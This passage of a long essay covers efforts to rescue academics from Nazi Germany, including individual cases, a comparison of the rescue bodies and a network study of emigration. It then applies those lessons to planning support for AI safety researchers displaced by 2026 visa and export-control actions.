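Five of the seven colleges made no such offer, and Brunauer could ask only because she had contacts with women's colleges. Still, the method was cheap and fast. Leff told Horowitz that the association seemed to many of these women to be the only place they could go.

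### Scholars without a host

Brecher's American friend Leslie C. Dunn, a zoologist at Columbia, was unusually well placed to help her. They had worked together in a Berlin laboratory, and in 1930 he invited her to spend part of a research fellowship in his laboratory, with a possibility of permanent work. The American consul in Hamburg refused her a visitor visa, apparently because she had suggested she might stay.

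She went to the University of Kiel instead. In 1933 the university dismissed the head of her laboratory and closed the laboratory, and that November she returned to Vienna because she had nothing left to live on. Przibram gave her a room in his institute and some administrative work. In December she asked Dunn by letter to help her find a research place in the United States.

Dunn helped run both the Columbia faculty's fund for displaced scholars and the Emergency Committee. But the fund paid for visiting professors, and Brecher had never been a professor and was asking to do research. Even a sympathetic friend could make only a weak case for her, and she never got to Columbia.

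Three years earlier she had needed only a visitor visa, but her career had since been ruined, and she now needed an American institution to pay her or vouch for her.

In March 1938 the Nazis expelled 18 of the institute's 33 staff because of their Jewish descent. Brecher went to Cardiff on an unpaid research visit soon afterward but had to return to Vienna. On 14 September 1942 the Nazis deported her to Maly Trostinec, a killing site near Minsk, and murdered her when she arrived four days later. She was one of at least seven researchers from the institute who died in the Holocaust.

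Ludwig Hirszfeld, a microbiologist in Warsaw, had a much stronger reputation and some of the money he needed. In 1940 the American Cyanamid Company, a chemical firm, agreed to pay for him, his wife and his daughter to leave Poland. His supporters tried hard to find him a university appointment but failed. The Germans forced the family into the Warsaw Ghetto. Hirszfeld later escaped and survived the war in hiding.

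Some scholars who were refused help in one country found refuge in another. Regine Kapeller-Adler, a 38-year-old physician, ran a medical diagnostics laboratory in Vienna and had developed a widely used pregnancy test. After Germany annexed Austria, she wrote to Levene in New York and asked for any post, "even very modest", that would let her come with her husband and four-year-old daughter. Levene declined. He had already sponsored as many immigrants as he could afford, and he thought her chances of a medical post were "practically negligible". The family went to Britain, where she got a position at the University of Edinburgh.

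Others survived after the Emergency Committee turned them down. The Northeastern University project *Rediscovering the Refugee Scholars of the Nazi Era* traces the people in the Committee's files whom the Committee could not help. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the project has drawn attention to four women scientists with doctorates whom the Committee refused. One of them, the Hungarian nuclear chemist Elizabeth Rona, reached the United States anyway in 1941. Another, the microbiologist Marguerite Lwoff, survived in France.

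The Committee's refusal left these women to find another way out, but it did not determine what happened to them. Kapeller-Adler was lucky that her search ended in Britain. Brecher also reached Britain in 1938 but could not stay.

### Offers they could not use

Leonard Polak, a professor of philosophy at Groningen in the Netherlands, seemed to have everything he needed to emigrate. His wealthy family agreed to pay his salary of $2,500 a year at the New School. The school then offered him a job, which qualified him for a non-quota visa that would also cover his wife and youngest daughter.

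Polak's two older daughters were too old for that visa. The New School admitted them as students, and the family firm paid their tuition, so they could apply for student visas. According to Leff, the plan failed largely because of the State Department. Polak died in the Sachsenhausen concentration camp in December 1941.

Przibram also had an American invitation, probably from Weiss, his former student. At first he did not want to leave without his wife. They reached the Netherlands before the war, but Germany occupied the country in May 1940, before they could move on.

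In March 1941 Przibram asked Fritz Knoll, the Nazi rector of the University of Vienna, to support his application to leave. Knoll had helped to expel Przibram from his own institute three years earlier. Knoll recommended approval, but the file went to a ministry in Berlin for the final decision, which made his support worthless. The Nazis sent Przibram and his wife to Theresienstadt in 1943. Przibram died there in May 1944, probably of malnutrition and exhaustion, and his wife killed herself the next day.

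Mieczyslaw Kolinski, a musicologist who had fled from Berlin to Belgium, had an offer from Northwestern University but could not get out. He survived the German occupation in hiding and later taught at the University of Toronto.

The economist Robert Liefmann came close to leaving only at the end of his life. He had taught at Freiburg since 1904 without holding a salaried chair, and at times he used a wheelchair because of a nervous illness. The Nazis withdrew his right to teach in 1933. Brintzinger writes in the biographical article *Liefmann, Robert* that he had opportunities to emigrate but never considered it. He had volunteered in the First World War, thought of himself as a patriotic German and believed that the persecution would not reach him. In 1935 he even left the university money in his will to promote economic theory.

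In October 1940 the Nazis deported the Jews of Baden, the region around Freiburg, to the Gurs internment camp in southern France. Liefmann, aged 66, and his sisters Martha and Else were among them. The French authorities still allowed some internees to emigrate.

Becker and colleagues write that Liefmann was about to leave for the United States to take up a post at New York University when he died. This doesn't necessarily contradict Brintzinger, since a man who had refused to leave Freiburg might well have wanted to leave Gurs. But the post is surprising, because Liefmann was in poor health, close to retirement age and had not taught for seven years, so he was unlikely to qualify for a non-quota visa as the State Department interpreted the law. He may have had friends at the university, or hoped to use the German quota.

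The authorities let him leave the camp to recover from his illness in the nearby village of Morlaàs, where he died on 21 March 1941. His sisters escaped to Switzerland. According to the University of Freiburg's *A House with a History*, the Nazi authorities had by then seized the family's home, which they rented to the Gestapo.

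## What the methods achieved, compared

The rescue efforts had very different rules about who could ask for help and who chose the scholars. The group placements in Istanbul and New York have separate rows in the table because they differed so much.

| Effort | Who could apply | Who decided | What it paid, and for how long | What the host promised | Scholars aided | Lasting posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
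| Academic Assistance Council (SPSL from 1936) | The scholar | The Council, after consulting referees | £182 or £250 a year to live on, for one or two years | Usually only a place to work | 49 direct grants in the first year; no later total | About 550 by February 1939, shared with other bodies |
| Emergency Committee | A university | Its executive committee | About $2,000 a year toward a salary, later much less; usually up to two years | "Virtual assurance" of a permanent post | 335 | Unknown |
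| Deposed Scholars Fund | A university or research institute | The Rockefeller Foundation | Typically half a salary, for one to three years | A probable permanent post | 199 | 99 of the 122 in the United States; unknown elsewhere |
| 1940 Emergency Program | Colleagues could suggest names | The Foundation's officers | Travel and two years' maintenance, $4,756 on average in 1940 | A temporary post for two years | 89 chosen, 52 reached America | Unknown |
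| Istanbul University | The Notgemeinschaft proposed names | The Turkish education minister | A full salary, usually for five years | A renewable contract | 42 at work by the end of 1933 | Few; most had left by 1949 |
| New School | Johnson looked for people himself | Alvin Johnson, advised by Emil Lederer | $4,000 a year, at first for two years | A two-year appointment | 14 in October 1933, about 180 in the end | Unknown |

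Only the Deposed Scholars Fund has its own count of permanent posts, and that count covers only the United States. The methods therefore can't be ranked by permanent posts, the outcome most of the rescuers wanted.

Their costs are easier to compare. At the mid-1930s exchange rate of about $5 to the pound, the Council's grant to a married scholar was worth roughly $1,250 a year. The $120,000 that Johnson raised paid 15 professors for two years, and would have funded 96 of these grants for one year. But the Council's scholars still had to find jobs, which Johnson's professors already had.

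The efforts also differed in who had to find a solution when the money ran out. In Britain and Istanbul it was the scholar, under a salary-sharing grant it was the university, and in the Rockefeller Foundation's wartime program it was the foundation.

### Why the totals cannot be added

Many scholars appear in more than one total. Curt Sachs received money from both the Emergency Committee and the Rockefeller Foundation. The New School gave temporary posts to most of the scholars in the Foundation's wartime program, so the school's total of 180 probably includes many of the Foundation's 52.

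Other scholars received help from different organizations as they moved. The mathematician Fritz John, for example, lived on an Academic Assistance Council grant in Cambridge before moving to Kentucky. Becker and colleagues note that a large share of the dismissed academics who reached the United States had come through Britain. More than a quarter of those who had gone to Britain by the beginning of 1935 ended up in America. The SPSL and an American committee could both reasonably claim to have helped a scholar who took this route.

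Dividing one of the totals by the number of academics dismissed in Germany doesn't give a rescue rate either, because the relief bodies also helped people from Austria, Czechoslovakia, France and elsewhere.

Even a single total can be misleading. The Forward's *Fund Helps Persecuted Scholars Reach Safe Havens* credits the Emergency Committee with helping to bring more than 330 scholars from Nazi Germany to the United States, but some were already there when their grants began.

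### What happened to the dismissed academics

It is more useful to trace everyone who lost a post. Becker and colleagues did this for 1,327 Jewish academics dismissed in Germany, recording where each was on 1 January of each year.

By January 1939, 74 percent of the academics had emigrated, compared with 31 percent of German Jews generally. By January 1945, the figures were 81 and 51 percent. Most of the academics who got out left quickly. By January 1935, 693 were abroad, though about 11 of them had returned to Germany by 1939. Of the 634 still in Germany at the beginning of 1935, slightly less than half left in the next four years.

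Six percent of the academics, about 80 of 1,327, were counted as "directly or indirectly murdered". This category includes people who killed themselves, such as Arthur Nicolaier, the discoverer of the tetanus bacterium, who died in 1942 when he was about to be deported to the Theresienstadt ghetto. It also includes 15 people who survived the camps, so the number who died was probably between 60 and 70.

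Many others died of illness or old age. Becker and colleagues counted someone who died in Germany in 1936 as not having emigrated, although he might have left later. In a 2021 version of the paper, they also calculated the emigration rate without people who had died of causes other than persecution by 1939, which raised it from 74 to 77 percent. The line between persecution and natural death is not always clear. For example, the chemist and Nobel laureate Fritz Haber died of heart failure while emigrating to Palestine.

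The difference between academics and other German Jews was 43 percentage points in 1939 and 30 points in 1945. Rescue organizations were not responsible for all of it. Most academics knew a foreign language, many had readers abroad, and most had lost their jobs in the first two years, which gave them an early reason to leave. The study also includes people with a single Jewish grandparent, whom the regime treated less harshly after 1935.

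Older academics were much less likely to have left by January 1935. Compared with academics under 30, the likelihood was 16 percentage points lower for those in their forties, 32 points lower for those in their fifties, and about 52 points lower for those over 60. These figures adjust for older men being exempt more often from the first dismissals.

Emigration rates also differed by rank. By 1939, 67 percent of the academics qualified to give their own lectures had emigrated. Given the overall rate, this means that about 91 percent of the more junior staff had emigrated.

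Emigration rates by age complicate the criticism of the Emergency Committee for preferring older scholars. The Committee gave no grants to anyone under 30, yet young academics in Germany emigrated at a higher rate than their seniors, so a grant may have done more to get a 55-year-old out of Germany than a 28-year-old. But many of the young people who left without help probably also left research, and some, such as Hedwig Klein, never got out.

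### How much did former colleagues help?

Becker and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether it helped to have colleagues who had already left. For each academic, they listed all the other dismissed Jewish academics who had worked in the same subject and city at some time between January 1929 and January 1933, and counted how many had emigrated by January 1935. The average was 11.

Simply comparing academics who had many such ties with those who had few would be misleading. A scholar might have had many ties because several universities had wanted him, and he would then have found it easier to leave even without them.

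To deal with this, the study first compared people with similar careers. It allowed for age, rank, languages, experience abroad and, above all, the cities and subjects in which each person had worked. The remaining differences in ties to early émigrés came mostly from the timing of moves between universities. The mathematician Stefan Cohn-Vossen, for example, moved from Göttingen to Cologne in 1930 and later emigrated early. Mathematicians who had joined Göttingen before he left had one more tie to an early émigré than those who arrived after.

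The study then used the exemption for front veterans, which delayed some dismissals until 1935. Academics dismissed early were much more likely to emigrate early, but whether a physicist's colleagues had served at the front in the First World War was unrelated to his own talent or contacts.

Becker and colleagues therefore estimated the effect using only the differences in ties that resulted from colleagues' early dismissals, a method economists call instrumental variables. For every ten additional colleagues dismissed early, an academic had about six more ties to early émigrés. The dismissals were not randomized, but for any given scholar, the number of colleagues dismissed early was close to chance.

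The two methods produced almost the same estimate. Ten more ties to early émigrés raised the probability of emigrating by 1939 by 5.3 percentage points in the first comparison and 5.0 points in the second. With the margin of error, the second figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 8 points. The effect on emigration by 1945 was also 5 points. In a short summary of the research, Becker and Mukand write about academics with "ten or more ties", but the estimate is for ten additional ties, regardless of how many a person already had.

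As a check, the paper gave academics false subjects but kept their real moves between cities, so that a physicist might get an art historian's colleagues. In 1,000 repetitions, none of the false networks produced an effect as large as the real one.

Five points is a modest effect for ten ties, almost as many as the average academic had in total. It is about the same as the effect of having worked abroad before 1933. But the average hides large differences:

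| Group or type of tie | Effect of ten more ties on the chance of emigrating by 1939 |
|---|---|
| All academics | 5.0 points |
| Academics still in Germany in January 1935 | 13.7 points |
| Ties to people who were still colleagues in January 1933 | 9.7 points |
| Ties to people who had stopped being colleagues by then | 5.0 points |
| Natural sciences and medicine | 3.5 points |
| Humanities and social sciences | 14.8 points |
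| Ties to probable relatives | About 4 points |
| Ties to other Jewish residents of the same city | None |

Ties to earlier émigrés made almost no difference for scholars who had left by 1935, probably because those émigrés had to settle somewhere before they could do much for anyone else.

Recent ties counted about twice as much as older ones, even when the older ones had lapsed only a year or two before. Recent colleagues may have known more about a scholar's current work, or émigrés with little time may have helped their closest colleagues first. This result is less certain than the main one because the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance and was smaller in the 2021 version of the paper, which defined recent colleagues slightly differently.

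The difference between fields is easier to explain. American science students had to read German, and universities abroad subscribed to German scientific journals, so a foreign chemist could judge a German chemist's papers for himself. A historian had usually written a few long books in German for German readers, so a former colleague who could vouch for him was much more valuable to him than to a chemist.

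Ties also mattered more in fields where scholars published fewer, longer works, including mathematics. They seem to have mattered less for scholars whose reputations later declined, perhaps because their colleagues already had doubts and said so. But emigration may have affected those later reputations, so this is weak evidence.

Colleagues also influenced where people went. Ten more ties to émigrés in the United States or Britain raised the chance of going to one of those countries by 43 percentage points and lowered the chance of going anywhere else by 30. Ties to émigrés in other countries had opposite effects of similar size. This suggests that colleagues influenced where a scholar went more than whether he left at all. Ties could also draw him to a place that later became dangerous, such as Paris, which Germany occupied in 1940.

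The dismissals could not provide random variation for this result, because losing a job pushed people out of Germany but not toward a particular country. The same problem affects another comparison. Former colleagues had a 5 percent chance of working in the same subject and foreign city for at least a year, compared with 0.3 percent for people in the same subject who had not been colleagues.

### The limits of the network study

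The study counts people as connected if they worked in the same subject and city, though some of them may hardly have known each other. It counts any emigration as a success. It covers only academics with Jewish ancestry, which leaves out people such as Kurt Friedrichs, who had a Jewish wife and was helped by the mathematician Richard Courant.

A colleague's early dismissal could also have frightened people into leaving, even if the colleague gave them no help. The paper's counterargument is that newspapers constantly reported the dismissals, so everyone knew the danger. This is reasonable, but seeing half their own department disappear may have alarmed people more than reading the news.

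The main difficulty in comparing rescue methods is that ties and grants often worked together. Becker and colleagues mention that Courant advised both the Academic Assistance Council and the Emergency Committee on which German mathematicians needed money. If he recommended a former colleague and a committee then funded that colleague, the estimated effect of the tie includes the effect of the grant, so the study can't show which mattered more.

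Having a famous friend did not always secure a scholar a position. Felix Hausdorff, one of the founders of topology, asked Courant to find him a research fellowship in the United States, but Courant could not find one. Hausdorff killed himself in 1942 after receiving deportation orders.

### Did the grants make the difference?

Committees could not observe a grant's effect because they could not know what would have happened to the same scholar without it. They could count how many of their scholars found jobs, but that number depended heavily on whom they had chosen.

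Suppose one fund chooses 100 famous scholars, 90 of whom would find permanent posts anyway, and its grants raise the number to 95. Another fund chooses 100 little-known scholars, 20 of whom would find permanent posts anyway, and its grants raise the number to 50. The first fund has a higher success rate, 95 percent compared with 50 percent, but its grants helped only five more scholars find posts, while the second fund's grants helped 30.

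Most of the rescue bodies chose more like the first fund, so their success rates don't show how many posts the grants added.

It would be wrong to conclude that the grants achieved nothing. Eminent scholars had only a moderate advantage in getting out of Germany, so fame alone did not guarantee escape, let alone a salary during the Depression. But universities also chose scholars for reasons that reference books did not record, such as a friendship or a gap in their teaching, and these may have mattered more than fame.

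The best evidence would come from comparing scholars whom a committee barely accepted with those it barely refused, since the two groups would have had similar prospects. This is possible in principle for the Emergency Committee, whose surviving files cover both successful and unsuccessful candidates. A fixed cutoff would have made the comparison easier. George Soros's emergency grants to scientists in the former Soviet Union in the 1990s had one, so economists could compare people on either side of it.

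Shortages of money could serve the same purpose. By May 1934 the Academic Assistance Council had spent almost all its funds. If it refused people that summer whom it would have supported a few months earlier, their refusal depended partly on when they happened to apply.

A simpler approach would be to match the grantee lists to the 1,327 academics and compare grantees with non-grantees of the same age, rank, field, reputation and number of ties. This would remove only some of the effect of selection, because the committees read letters of recommendation whose contents are not in the data.

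No published study appears to have made any of these comparisons for the scholars of the 1930s. Becker and colleagues recorded where people lived and worked but not who received a grant, and they left aid from relief bodies out of both their main estimates and the checks in their appendix. *The reception of refugee scholars from Nazi Germany in America*, a historical article, attributes the scholars' success both to their talents and to the Rockefeller Foundation and the Emergency Committee. Both explanations are plausible, but because the scholars were chosen for their talent, their success can't show how much each contributed.

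Research on later programs has the same weakness. Stephen Duggan's former institute, now called IIE, runs a Scholar Rescue Fund that has supported more than 900 scholars since 2002. IIE's *Announcing the Release of a Scholar Rescue Fund Impact Study* reports that 92 percent of the past fellows who responded to a survey said the fellowship had helped their later careers. But only 207 of the 439 surveyed responded, and recipients cannot easily know how they would have managed without the money.

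A blog post, *Does a career grant actually stop brain drain?* (2026), describes a study of ordinary career grants for scientists. The grants made little difference to scientists who already had other money and offers, and more to those who had neither. They had no clear connection with tenure or productivity. This study also compared scientists who won grants with those who didn't, rather than running an experiment, and the scientists were not refugees. Still, the results fit the expectation that a grant helps most when the recipient can't replace it.

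### What can be concluded without that evidence

Many academics left Germany without a grant or a group placement from any of the bodies in the table. The Council made 49 direct grants in its first year, the Emergency Committee placed about 100 scholars by 1935, and the Deposed Scholars Fund aided 151 by the end of 1936. Istanbul had taken 42 German academics by the end of 1933, and the New School 14. Even if nobody was counted twice, the total is only 356, about half of the 693 Jewish academics already abroad in January 1935. The Council made more grants in late 1934, but hardly enough to make up the difference. The others relied on savings, relatives, colleagues, smaller funds or the committees' letters and introductions.

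Johnson's and Turkey's group placements probably increased the total number of posts for displaced scholars, whatever would otherwise have happened to each person who took one. Johnson's posts did not exist until he raised the money for them. Turkey's chairs did exist, but the government might have filled them with people who were not refugees, since Albert Malche had first looked in Belgium and France. By contrast, if a university had one vacancy and would have hired some refugee anyway, a grant might only have changed which refugee got it, helping that scholar without increasing the number of refugees with jobs.

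Outside salary money could also add a post at an ordinary university, if the university would otherwise have hired no one. That was more likely when a department had no vacancy than when it was already looking for a professor. The funders' demand for a permanent post therefore had a hidden drawback, because the universities best able to promise one were often those that could have hired someone without the grant.

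Of the scholars chosen for the wartime program, 58 percent reached America, while 81 percent of the earlier fund's American scholars had permanent posts. But each wartime grant that worked may have made more difference than a typical grant in the 1930s, because the alternative was often worse than unemployment. A scholar in France in the autumn of 1940 needed an American appointment to get a non-quota visa, and had little time to find one himself. Some might have escaped through Varian Fry or on an emergency visitor visa. For the rest, the Foundation's offer was probably the only way to the United States.

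## Planning for displaced AI safety researchers

The committees of 1933 had to invent their methods while the first applications were already arriving, but funders of AI safety research still have time to prepare. AI safety researchers work to make AI systems controllable, well understood or safe to deploy. Events in 2026 showed how some could lose their jobs, their right to live where they work, or access to the systems they study, although no government is purging them.

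### Where they work and who pays them

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025, counted about 600 full-time technical staff in AI safety and 500 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. A reader objected that the count left out dozens of organizations, so the true number was probably higher. Even so, the field is small, about the size of the group of academics whom Germany dismissed.

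Most AI safety researchers work in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford or Washington, according to the online essay *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*. American universities and companies led the field in ETO's 2024 analysis of publications, *The state of global AI safety research*, so American visa policy matters more than any other country's.

AI companies don't publish the nationalities of their staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that in 2023 roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the share who need a visa must be lower.

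Many of the researchers who need a visa hold an H-1B, a temporary visa for specialized jobs that an employer has to sponsor. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved 219 Anthropic workers for H-1Bs between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, but this figure covers every kind of job at the company. Researchers with strong records can apply for an O-1A, which requires meeting at least three criteria of achievement.

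Large AI companies pay their own safety staff, and the British government funds its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Independent research groups rely more on philanthropy, above all on Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. In safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences, researchers thank it more than ten times as often as any other philanthropic funder.

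### What could displace them

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the AI company Anthropic's two most advanced models. The controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards, and that Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release.

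Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen evidence only of a narrow bypass that exposed minor software flaws. The company could not screen users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

The order applied to models and didn't dismiss any researchers or cancel any visas. But it expressly covered "foreign national Anthropic employees", so for 18 days a foreign researcher at the company who studied Mythos 5 would have had to stop or work on something else. According to Just Security, officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at American AI companies from the most advanced models altogether, but the industry talked them out of it. A lasting ban of that kind would displace researchers even if they kept their jobs, salaries and visas.

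The government could do something similar again. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the June order made a nominally voluntary scheme for reviewing new models compulsory, though it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

Anthropic is also in a wider dispute with the administration. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to drop restrictions on some military uses. In October, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel".

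Companies list many unlikely dangers in these filings, so the warning isn't evidence of a plan. Still, the idea is not far-fetched, since Rahman reports that the government has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from a program that many foreign workers must go through to get a green card (permanent residence).

General visa policy affects many more people than any action against one company. On 8 June, a federal judge struck down a $100,000 fee on certain H-1B petitions. The fee returned within days while an appeals court considered the case, then became uncollectable again on 24 July (University of Michigan International Center, *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated*, 2026). The appeals court did not decide whether the fee was lawful (Maurer, *Appeals Court Blocks $100,000 H-1B Fee for Now*, 2026).

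The administration has separately proposed a $103,265 fee on some H-1B petitions. It also wants to end the 60-day grace period in which foreign workers who lose their jobs can stay in the country and look for another sponsor.

Researchers can also lose their jobs without any change in visa rules, if a government closes a safety team or a company or foundation stops funding one. In 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept it open. One philanthropy funds so much of the independent work that a change in its priorities could leave several organizations short of money at once. Their foreign employees would then have visa problems too.

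### Help that already exists

MATS, a nonprofit that trains new AI safety researchers in Berkeley and London, has a small fallback for people with visa problems. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, the advertisement for its 12-week summer fellowship, offered London as an alternative for people who could not get an American visa. For the autumn fellowship, MATS also promised help with immigration to Berkeley. These arrangements are for new fellows and last a few months, so they would do little for someone who had just lost a permanent job.

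It is unclear whether any funder of AI safety research has a plan for displaced researchers. Modern scholar rescue funds, such as those run by Cara and IIE, are for academics in danger, so an engineer from Toronto whose American visa has run out is unlikely to qualify.

Visa routes are easier to find. The annual limit on new H-1B visas does not apply to universities or nonprofit research organizations. A proposed $103,265 fee would apply to certain petitions that fall under the limit, according to Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027*. A researcher who lost a job at a company could therefore be much cheaper for a university or research nonprofit to sponsor than for another company. The old non-quota visa gave universities a similar advantage.

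Britain is the obvious alternative, since it is recruiting foreign scientists and its Global Talent visa does not require a job offer. In *After Trump's reelection, these U.S. scientists found jobs in the U.K*, Hamilton (2026) interviewed three scientists who are moving there from American universities. However, none of this recruiting is specific to AI safety.

### Where the comparison with the 1930s fails

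Nobody is trying to drive AI safety researchers out of public life or kill them. A researcher who loses an American visa can usually go home or to a third country. Some would be in danger at home, and their situation is closer to that of the scholars driven from Nazi Germany. For the rest, the right precedent is Britain in 1934, when A. V. Hill worried that dismissed academics would survive but no longer work as scholars.

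Refugee academics looked for work during a depression, while people with AI skills are in demand almost everywhere. *US is losing immigrant tech talent due to H-1B visa uncertainty* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes technology workers who find well-paid jobs in countries with more stable immigration laws. A displaced safety researcher would probably find AI work quickly, but it might not be in safety. If so, a fund would be competing mainly with other employers, and its grant would have to be large enough to affect the researcher's choice.

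The Academic Assistance Council could keep a scholar in research on £182 a year. The nonprofit MATS, in its job advertisement *Impact Analyst*, offers $140,000 to $185,000 for someone to study how well its programs work, and the largest AI companies pay their researchers considerably more. A maintenance grant today could support someone between jobs, but few people would choose one over a proper salary.

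Safety researchers also need computing power, and the cost is rising. MATS gave each summer fellow $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. By autumn the allowance was $8,000 a month, nearly twice the summer rate and more than the fellows' stipend of $5,000.

Funding doesn't always give researchers access to the models they want to study. In the weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5, Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test its safeguards. But Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a top British safety institute. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the administration's unpublished rules for new models even allow companies to share those models with foreign governments. A small research group in London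 or Toronto has less bargaining power than a government institute. Researchers who study unreleased models might have to change subject if they moved there, though those who study publicly available models could move with little loss.

A refugee chemist could discuss everything he knew with his new colleagues, but a researcher from an AI company has usually signed a confidentiality agreement and may also be subject to export law. American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country.

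Just Security explains that companies can manage this by vetting staff and restricting the few jobs that involve controlled material. Nationals of some partner countries can see certain material without a license, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exemption. If a job needs a license, the employer has to apply separately for each person and keep them away from the controlled work until it is granted. A host that has never done this would need to consult a lawyer before seeking a salary grant.

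Remote work may let some researchers leave the country without leaving their jobs. Some MATS fellows, for example, took part remotely in the summer of 2026. Large companies can also move staff between offices. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding there. The people who most need a fund are probably those without such an employer, including nonprofit staff, students and independent researchers.

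### When to act, and for whom

A fund first needs a rule for when to start spending. In 1940, American visas became harder to get while the Rockefeller Foundation's officers were still debating their program, which is strong evidence that delay did harm then.

A fund today should not necessarily move people at the first sign of trouble. A researcher who moved their family to London in mid-June 2026 because of the export order or the $100,000 fee would have seen that reason disappear within six weeks.

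The fund could have two triggers for paying. It could pay immediately for help that is easy to reverse, such as a lawyer and three months' salary, but pay for a move only when someone has lost a job, a visa or essential access and is unlikely to get it back soon. If the government ends the 60-day grace period after a layoff, researchers will need the lawyer before they are laid off.

Eligibility rules should not require a long career. Under the written rules of every large program of her time, Hedwig Klein was too junior to qualify. This is very good evidence that such rules excluded capable people, though no one can say how many more would have escaped under looser ones.

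A fund for AI safety researchers could easily make the same mistake, because many people in the field are new. MATS alone has trained 446 fellows in four years, and about 80 percent of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. A fund that asked for a doctorate or a list of journal articles would miss many of them, as well as people who did their best work inside a company and can't show it to anyone.

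Resignations are harder to judge than dismissals. Joe Benton and Josh Engels left Anthropic and Google in 2026 for independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). They left by choice and can apply for ordinary grants. But James Franck also resigned by choice in 1933, and a rule that counted only dismissals would have excluded him. A fund should decide beforehand what kind of pressure makes a resignation count as displacement.

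Thomas Appleget concluded in 1940 that handing the choice of scholars to another body would be a smoke screen, since that body would rely on the same experts. This reliance is even more likely in AI safety, a field of a thousand or so people. Nobody has compared the scholars chosen by different kinds of judges, so we can't tell from the record which method picked the best people.

The letters Laurel Leff found are strong evidence that judges let prejudice affect their decisions. A panel whose members all know one another is also open to milder forms of favoritism. Some judges should come from outside the field, and every judge should declare which applicants they have worked with or funded.

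They should also score each application and set a pass mark before they start. The fund could then follow the applicants just above and just below the mark for a few years to estimate what its grants achieved. None of the 1930s bodies did this. It would cost almost nothing, although with 25 grants the estimate would be rough.

### What to pay for

The fund has to decide how much of each salary to pay and for how long. The Rockefeller Foundation shared scholars' salaries with universities and reduced its grants over time. These grants usually led to permanent posts in the United States, but this is weak evidence for copying the Foundation's terms, because it chose people whom universities already meant to keep.

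Requiring hosts to share a researcher's salary makes sense when they have money of their own, but it may exclude those that don't. For these hosts, the better model is Alvin Johnson, who raised the full cost of his professors before he hired them. It is well documented that he created new posts this way. A fund could offer both shared-salary and full-cost grants and ask hosts to show their accounts.

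The Emergency Committee had no good way to enforce the "virtual assurance" it asked of universities. Curt Sachs's case shows how unreliable such an assurance could be. For most of the Committee's scholars, though, no one has counted how many hosts kept their promises.

If an AI safety nonprofit gets most of its funding from one foundation, its promise to take over a salary in two years amounts to a promise to ask that foundation for more money. The foundation might as well decide at the start whether it is willing to pay.

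A more useful commitment would be short and specific. The host could sign a two-year contract, name the models and computing power the researcher can use, and agree to sponsor a visa. It could also promise six months' notice if it can't keep the researcher, to give them time to look elsewhere.

Travel and legal costs are small next to salaries, but leaving them unpaid can prevent someone from arriving. Otto Meyerhof lost his reservations in Lisbon because the Rockefeller Foundation's agent there had no ready money. This is only one case, but the agent himself described the problem at the time, and an inexpensive remedy is available. Someone at the fund should be able to approve a few thousand dollars on the same day, without waiting for a committee.

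Planners should ask about a researcher's family in the first conversation. Marc Bloch would not leave his grown sons, and Leonard Polak needed separate student visas for his older daughters. An offer to one person can fail because of a relative, though these cases don't show how often families held scholars back.

A modern family might face a similar problem. The O-1 visa does not let a spouse work, which Illinois Tech's *O-1A the best U.S. work visa* (2026) calls its main downside. The whole family may also have to travel abroad to get green cards, because in May 2026 the US immigration service told officers to treat applications from inside the country as "extraordinary discretionary relief". *Trump admin walks back green card memo as Asian backlogs loom* (Samson, 2026) reports that the government later said this only restated existing law.

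Immigration lawyers and their partners have since sued over two policies that they say make it hard or impossible to get a green card without leaving the country. The fund's first form should therefore ask whether the researcher's partner needs to work, how old any children are, and whether anyone has an application pending.

### Preparing places in advance

The Notgemeinschaft's 1936 list of displaced scholars came out late and contained errors, as is likely with any register compiled during a crisis. There's little evidence that anyone found a post through the list, since many of the people on it must have found theirs before it appeared.

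The AI safety field has about a thousand people, so a funder could compile a better list now. But a file recording foreign researchers' employers and visa problems could do harm if it leaked or if a court ordered the funder to hand it over. The founders of the Academic Assistance Council had a similar worry about scholars' relatives in Germany.

A detailed register of hosts would be safer than a detailed register of researchers. The funder could record how many people each host can take, which visas it can sponsor, what computing power it has and whether a lawyer has checked its export controls. Researchers could choose to add themselves, giving only a name, a specialty and contact details. The funder would need to check the entries about twice a year.

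When a whole team closes, placing its members as a group may be easier than placing them one by one. Philipp Schwartz's success in Ankara shows that a group placement can be fast, but it may not be possible to arrange one on demand, because hosts like Istanbul and the New School were rare.

A team that shares code and methods would lose less by moving together. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* mentions existing shared offices, including LISA in London, and argues for opening more in North American cities with many technology workers. A hub in Toronto would suit people who have to leave the United States but want to stay in a similar time zone. London has more researchers, but Constantin reports that the American companies' expansion there is squeezing local startups, and a small nonprofit would compete with those companies for staff.

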